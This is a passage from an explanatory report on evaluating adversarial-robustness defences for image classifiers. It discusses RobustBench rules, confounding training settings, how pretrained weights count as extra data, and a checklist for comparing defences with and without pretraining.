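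RobustBench avoids part of this problem by excluding the defences that are hardest to attack: classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers that give random answers, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. Ensemble Everything Everywhere and the diffusion purifiers are randomised, so they don't qualify. Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, concede that these rules may discourage research on the excluded defences. They flag an entry as potentially unreliable if the gradient-free part of AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. One flagged model's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when they restarted the gradient-free attack 30 times.

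Papers can also report uncertainty from the wrong source of variation. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.02 points. This shows that the attack is repeatable on fixed weights, but not how much robust accuracy would vary between training runs.

### How far minor settings move the score

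Lipton and Steinhardt complain that papers too often propose several changes at once without the ablations that would show which of them mattered. Sometimes one change produced the whole gain, but readers wrongly conclude that they need every change, and the authors appear to have done more work than they did. One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples comes from language modelling, where a series of papers credited their gains to new network designs. Another group later traced these gains to better tuning of the training settings. When that group tuned every design equally, the best was the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997.

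Published adversarial training methods also differ in their basic training settings, which confounds comparisons between them. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 methods for CIFAR-10. Most initial learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.3, training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batches contained from 32 to 256 images. Four methods used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two stopped training early.

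In plain adversarial training, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Smaller weight decay values made the network learn faster but overfit more. The settings used for TRADES and those used by Rice and colleagues produced scores about 5 points apart. They differ in weight decay, how the attack's starting point is chosen and how batch normalisation works during the attack.

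The next table shows several of the other changes. WRN-34-10 is a Wide ResNet with 34 layers.

| Change | Network and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW instead of SGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | WRN-34-10, PGD | 56.6% | 50.2% |
| The same, with the learning rate raised fourfold | WRN-34-10, PGD | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Smoother target labels | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.2% | 53.0% |
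| Different batch-normalisation mode during the attack | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over ten epochs | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.5% | 48.3% |

Some of these settings have little effect, but others change the results more than the methods under comparison do. The 7-point effect of weight decay is nearly twice the largest gain that Chen and colleagues got from pretraining on CIFAR-10's own images, and more than twice what probably remains of the gain from robust ImageNet pretraining. If two runs differ in weight decay, we can't attribute a gap of a few points between them to their starting weights.

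The batch-size rows also show that identical settings don't always make a comparison fair. Quadrupling the batch size at the same learning rate lowered the result by 6.4 points, but raising the learning rate in proportion recovered all but 1.1 of them. The AdamW result has a similar weakness, because Pang and colleagues started AdamW at one fixed learning rate and a search might have found a better one. Their experiments covered CIFAR-10 without extra data, so the best settings for fine-tuning a pretrained network could be quite different, which is another reason to tune each of the four runs separately.

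One test shows how a weak attack can hide a loss of robustness. Some methods stop each training attack soon after it succeeds, which makes the early training images easier. One version of this raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under PGD but by 2.5 under AutoAttack, so a paper that tested only with PGD would have reported almost no loss of robustness.

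Poor training settings can also make a good method look bad. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with their recommended settings, it set a new record on the AutoAttack benchmark at the time. Rice and colleagues had found that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match most of the newer methods, but some of those methods might have done better if all of them had been well tuned.

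#### How often papers run the controls

The list of 21 methods comes closest to an audit of these practices, but it records training settings and not starting weights, random seeds or failed runs. Bunzel points out that RobustBench covers only robust models, with no undefended baselines for comparison. Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately chose their examples from work by established researchers, including themselves, and didn't measure how common the problem is. None of this evidence shows how often papers on pretrained defences report all four runs of the two-by-two comparison.

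### What counts as extra data on RobustBench

RobustBench has a column that marks entries trained with extra data. Croce and colleagues highlight extra data because it clearly improves both clean and robust accuracy, and they add that it is often the set of images that Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019. Their description of the column doesn't mention pretrained weights, but the entries show how the organisers treat them. The examples below come from a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from about 2024, which Carlini used in a test question for language models.

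| Source of the additional training | Example | Marked as extra data? |
|---|---|---|
| Real images from outside the dataset | Carmon and colleagues' network | Yes |
| Weights pretrained on ImageNet | Hendrycks and colleagues' network; three XCiT transformers | Yes |
| Weights pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself | Chen and colleagues' ensemble | No |
| Images from a generative model | Networks trained with up to 100 million synthetic images | No |

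Pretrained weights count as extra data if they were trained on images from outside the defence's own training set. By this standard, the ImageNet-pretrained models in Ensemble Everything Everywhere used extra data, although the paper says they didn't.

RobustBench's mark for extra data doesn't show how the outside images were used. A network trained directly on 500,000 extra pictures gets the same tick as one that started from ImageNet weights. Croce and colleagues' example entry for submitters has a single yes-or-no field, "additional_data", which the submitter fills in by hand, and no field for the starting weights. Someone who wants to compare only networks trained from random weights therefore has to read each paper.

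Entries without a tick aren't necessarily comparable with each other either. In the 2024 copy, the highest entry with neither a tick nor a note about synthetic images was 34th, with a robust accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 71.1% for the leader. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the highest such entry is 13th, about ten points behind the leader. Those gaps also reflect differences in network size and method, but a new defence trained only on the original images shouldn't be compared with the top of the table.

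Copies or near copies of test images in the pretraining set can inflate a score far more than the same number of unrelated images, and the column doesn't cover this overlap. Finding it requires searching the pretraining set, which outsiders can't do when the training images are private, as they are for OpenAI's CLIP.

### What the checklists ask for

The best-known checklist in this field comes from Carlini and colleagues, who divide its items into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Ablations are among the special cases. The checklist asks researchers to

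- remove combinations of the defence's components and attack what is left;
- attack a similar network without the defence and confirm that the attack succeeds;
- explain why the components of a combined defence should work well together.

If a defence has an adjustable constant that supposedly makes attacks harder, researchers should also show that a bad value leaves the network vulnerable.

Most items on the checklist test the attack. Suppose a group removes its defence from a pretrained network and robust accuracy falls to zero. The attack passes the check, but the result doesn't show whether plain adversarial training from the same weights would have worked as well as the new defence. No item covers the origin of the starting weights, so a paper can satisfy the whole checklist without separating the effect of pretraining from the effect of the defence.

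Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and point out that some of the strongest defences, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't.

Their advice on comparisons with earlier work is more useful here. If a defence originally claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should compare their results with 80%. By this rule, a new purifier may have improved on DiffPure even if it scores well below the figure in DiffPure's original paper.

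Croce and colleagues extended the checklist to defences that adapt at test time. When they evaluated nine such defences, they added some useful checks to the comparison with the static model. For some randomised defences, they fixed the random seed to test whether the benefit came from the optimisation or the randomness. They also gave the attacker access to any extra networks. Seven of the nine defences had such a network, so a full account of pretraining has to cover these networks as well as the classifier.

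### Isolating a mechanism or measuring a system

Whether a paper needs a from-scratch run depends on its aim. Lipton and Steinhardt accept both understanding and building an accurate system as legitimate aims. Researchers have to train from random weights to find out whether a defence works independently of pretraining. If they want the most robust classifier for a given budget, they can use any weights, and a from-scratch run would spend money on a network that nobody intends to use.

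RobustBench mostly measures whole systems. On ImageNet, for example, Croce and colleagues let each entry choose its own image size and cropping, which they treat as design choices like the architecture. This suits users who want to download a robust model. But they also say that the leaderboard should identify the most successful ideas for training robust models, and a ranking of whole systems is a poor guide to which ideas work best.

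SODEF is a clear example, since its system ranked 12th of 95 in the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, five places below the network it was built on. A user who picks SODEF gets a fairly robust classifier, but could get a better one by using the original network alone.

Filtering the leaderboard by architecture and amount of synthetic data helps somewhat to isolate the effect of a defence. The fifth-ranked entry used a new loss function and scored 67.7% with a WRN-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images. The sixth-ranked entry used the same architecture and number of synthetic images and scored 67.3%. The 0.4-point difference is within sampling error if we treat the scores as independent, so the synthetic images probably explain far more of the high ranking than the loss does. This comparison is possible only because the two entries happen to share a network and a similar training set.

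The dispute is mainly about when to train from scratch, since choosing a defence for a pretrained system and showing that a defence works in general both require a strong attack and a well-tuned baseline with the same pretrained weights. Without that baseline, the builder of a system can't tell whether the defence is worth its extra computation. A paper needs a from-scratch run if it claims that its defence works in general, or that its success doesn't come from pretraining. If that run would take too much computation, the paper can limit its claim to the pretrained models it tested. The tests on pretrained networks that Hendrycks and colleagues asked for show whether a defence is useful in a pretrained system, but not whether it works in general.

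### A checklist in order of work

The order matters because a mistake in an early step wastes the computation spent on later ones.

1. **Settle the attack.** Design an attack for each defended network and strengthen it until further steps, restarts and transferred images stop lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program that loads only the original defence and data. That program should also confirm that every image stays within the bound.

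2. **Strengthen the baseline.** Tune plain adversarial training from the same pretrained weights, including its weight decay, learning rate and batch size. Choose the checkpoint by robust accuracy on validation images. If the new defence no longer wins, the remaining runs may be unnecessary.

3. **Run the four cells.** Use one architecture and give each run the same tuning effort. Check robust accuracy on the training images to make sure that the from-scratch networks have learned the task. If the undefended networks all score zero, use plain adversarial training in place of "no defence" or test at smaller bounds as well.

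4. **Add controls for data and compute.** List every pretrained part, including generators and purifiers, with its training images. Search for test images among them. Then try a longer from-scratch schedule, pretraining on the target images alone, or the same extra images without pretraining, depending on which explanation is most plausible.

5. **Report uncertainty and failed runs.** Publish all four scores, the number of test images and the result for each image. Repeat the training with several seeds, and state whether the pretraining was repeated too. Describe runs that failed and the settings tried, and leave their cells empty in the calculation of the interaction.
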